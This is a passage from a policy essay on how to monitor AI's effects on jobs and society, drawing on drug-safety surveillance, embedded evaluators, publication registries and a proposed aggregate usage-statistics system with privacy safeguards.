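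Collecting reports takes few resources, although somebody has to read them and guard against organised campaigns. The strongest objection is that people report only effects that they notice and suspect AI of causing. Drug regulators have decades of experience with this problem.

### What drug regulators learned

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of medicines, but usually don't. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Even for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

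Reports work best for rare, strange harms. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that appeared unusually often in US reports after Covid-19 vaccination. Reports work badly when the harm is already common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after more than five years on the market, because a clinical trial revealed the risk. Similarly, some graduates failed to find jobs long before AI, so a graduate who can't find one now has little reason to suspect AI.

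In 2007 Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to search actively for side effects. The FDA set up Sentinel, a network of health insurers and hospital systems that keep their records in a common format. To find out, for example, how many people had a stroke within a month of starting a certain drug, the FDA sends them a computer program. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and normally sends back only totals, so patients' records stay with the organisation.

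These records show how many people took a drug without being harmed, which voluntary reports can't. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have been more willing to report problems with a new drug than with warfarin, which they had prescribed for more than 50 years. The FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare the two drugs and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. A later and more careful study of older patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut. The first comparison had corrected a false impression, but it was too reassuring about bleeding in the gut.

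Parts of this system would be hard to copy for AI. Insurance records show who took which drug, but payroll records don't show who used AI. A drug also mostly harms the people who take it, while a translator can lose work to an AI model she has never used. Researchers would therefore have to link AI use to outcomes across whole occupations, regions or firms. The FDA can require a warning or press a company to withdraw a drug, but no agency has comparable powers over a society-wide effect of AI.

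### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evidence never leaves an AI company, such as records of how much research its unreleased models do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

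Amodei's proposal was part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so evaluators would most obviously study dangerous capabilities and the automation of research. Studying the automation of research is valuable for monitoring. An evaluator could take a fixed sample of Anthropic's past work, have the same people rate it every quarter alongside new work, and check whether the rise in the R&D Automation Index was real. Employment and public trust are further from the plan's purpose, so an evaluator is unlikely to study them unless the terms of access include them. Including them would require little from a company beyond a few more evaluators.

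Evaluators may come to see things as the company does. Large US banks have long had government examiners working in their offices, and in 2009 David Beim, a Columbia professor, reported to the New York Fed that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks. Moving examiners to a different bank every few years helps. The problem is harder with AI companies, because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them, while a bank can't remove its examiners. Evaluators who know they could lose access may defer to the company even if it never threatens to exclude them.

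### Who pays, and who knows that a study exists

Evaluators and researchers can report bad news more safely if they don't depend on one company for money. Their funding could come from the government or from a levy on the industry. A 0.05% levy on combined industry revenue of $100 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough to pay for the study in the earlier example, and no company could leave the cost to its rivals.

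The Health Effects Institute in Boston is an encouraging precedent. Since 1980 the US government and car makers have shared the cost of its research on air pollution. When industry groups disputed studies that linked fine particles to premature deaths, the institute reanalysed the data and in 2000 confirmed the main findings. But either side can withdraw its money, and a government may dislike findings about AI and jobs as much as a company does.

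Independence also requires outsiders to know which studies exist. Drug companies have to tell the FDA about the trials they run to get a drug approved, so researchers can compare those trials with what journals publish. Erick Turner and colleagues did this for antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and companies had published 37 of them. Of the other 36, companies had published three accurately, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

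AI companies could likewise announce the question and method of a study before seeing the result. This would cost almost nothing, and outsiders would know that the company had looked, which would make a bad result harder to hide. But unlike a drug company, which has no data until it recruits patients, an AI company already holds its usage records. Its economists could run the analysis privately and announce only the studies whose results they liked. To prevent this, an outside body would have to control the data or log every analysis.

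If these arrangements fail, employees may be the only people who know about a study the company has withheld. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. California's frontier AI law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it probably wouldn't protect an economist who leaked a study of falling employment. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report something illegal or dangerous, and withholding such a study is generally legal. Broader protection would therefore work best alongside a duty to publish. But if the law protected all leaks, an employee might release users' private conversations or an analysis with a serious mistake in it. The law could reduce both risks by protecting reports to a regulator first, and reports to the press only if the regulator does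 nothing.

### A minimal system

Several of these ideas could be combined in a small system. For example, the three largest AI companies could each give the national statistics office a quarterly table of how many times people used their models for each kind of work task in each region, without handing over any conversations. The office would add the tables together and compare the totals with payroll records that show each worker's age, occupation and region.

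US wage records would first have to include occupations, as Palagashvili proposes. Classifying ten million conversations would cost only about $4,900 at the 2024 price of Anthropic's Clio. Most of the total cost would be for staff, security and legal work.

The table shows what the office might find over one year in two invented regions.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly AI uses per bookkeeper | 10 → 60 | 10 → 20 |
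| Bookkeepers aged 22 to 25 | 2,000 → 1,760 (−12%) | 2,000 → 1,940 (−3%) |
| People aged 22 to 25 in jobs with little AI use | 50,000 → 49,000 (−2%) | 50,000 → 49,000 (−2%) |

Youth employment fell everywhere, so the office first subtracts the 2% fall in jobs with little AI use. That leaves a fall of 10 percentage points for young bookkeepers in Region A and 1 point in Region B. Heavier AI use might explain the difference of 9 points, or about 180 jobs.

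Comparing one pair of regions proves little, since the largest accounting firm in Region A might have moved away. With a hundred regions, such local events would mostly cancel out. The office could also check the order of events, because if young bookkeepers lost work before AI use rose, AI probably didn't start the decline. Because the payroll records follow individuals, the office could see whether people who left bookkeeping were out of work or had moved to other jobs, such as teaching.

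No company could do this alone, because its own records can't distinguish a fall in AI use from customers switching to a rival.

### What it would still miss

The totals would understate growth in AI use if people moved to models outside the system. Suppose AI use for bookkeeping grows from 100 million to 150 million requests a quarter while the three companies' share falls from 70% to 50%. They would report a rise from 70 million to 75 million, or 7%, when the true rise was 50%. The office could correct for this by regularly surveying people about which AI products they use.

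Business use of AI is hard to locate. If an insurer based in Region A automates work that its clerks do in Region B, the companies' records may place that use at the insurer's head office. The system would then show heavy AI use in Region A and lost jobs in Region B, wrongly suggesting that jobs disappear where AI is used less. Competition between regions can also distort the comparison. If bookkeepers in Region A use AI to win customers from Region B, jobs may disappear in Region B, where people use AI less.

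Remote work remains a problem because regions that use a lot of AI may also have many people working from home. The office would need data on both.

The tables would not show effects on beliefs. In the invented case of the slightly biased assistant, they would record 100 million questions about the policy whether or not the answers were biased. The office could add a yearly survey of opinions and trust, but to find out what the assistant had said, it would still need the kind of access that Article 40 gives. The tables would not show a company's growing power either. The companies could add a line for their own internal use of AI, which would take very little work and give some warning of automated research.

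### Protecting people from the system

Even totals can reveal private facts. If a county made 212 requests for help with bankruptcy law, and published figures for all but one of its villages add up to 209, anyone can work out that the last village made three. In a small village, neighbours might guess who made them. Statistical offices deal with this by merging small places, withholding small numbers or adding slight random errors. All three methods make the data less useful for studying rare problems.

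Surveillance is a bigger danger, because a government with access to people's conversations could look for its critics. The minimal system doesn't give it that access, but totals can also be dangerous. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the army plan their forced removal. Wartime legislation then weakened the confidentiality of census records, so a promise in today's law may not bind a future government. The most reliable protection is not to collect sensitive details. Sentinel's design also helps, because the companies keep the records and can refuse an improper question, or at least force the government to go to court.

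Trade secrets are easier to protect. If the office publishes only combined totals, each of the three companies can subtract its own figures but learns only the other two companies' combined figures. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figures exactly. The office would also have to withhold any total that came almost entirely from one company.

Small firms would only have to add their workers' occupations to what they already report, and large employers could start first. Only the largest AI companies would have to report AI use, and lawmakers could set the threshold by number of users, as the DSA does.

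Companies might also distort the published figures to make themselves look better. If politicians began to criticise companies whose models replaced workers, a company could instruct its classifier to record a doubtful case as "helping a bookkeeper" rather than "doing the books". The statistics office could catch this by sending each company the same 1,000 artificial conversations every quarter, with correct labels known only to the office, and comparing the results. It would have to mix them in with real traffic so that companies couldn't treat them differently. Companies would also have less reason to distort the figures if the law barred the government from using them to tax or punish individual companies. Regulators who wanted to act against a company would then have to gather their own evidence, which would be slower.
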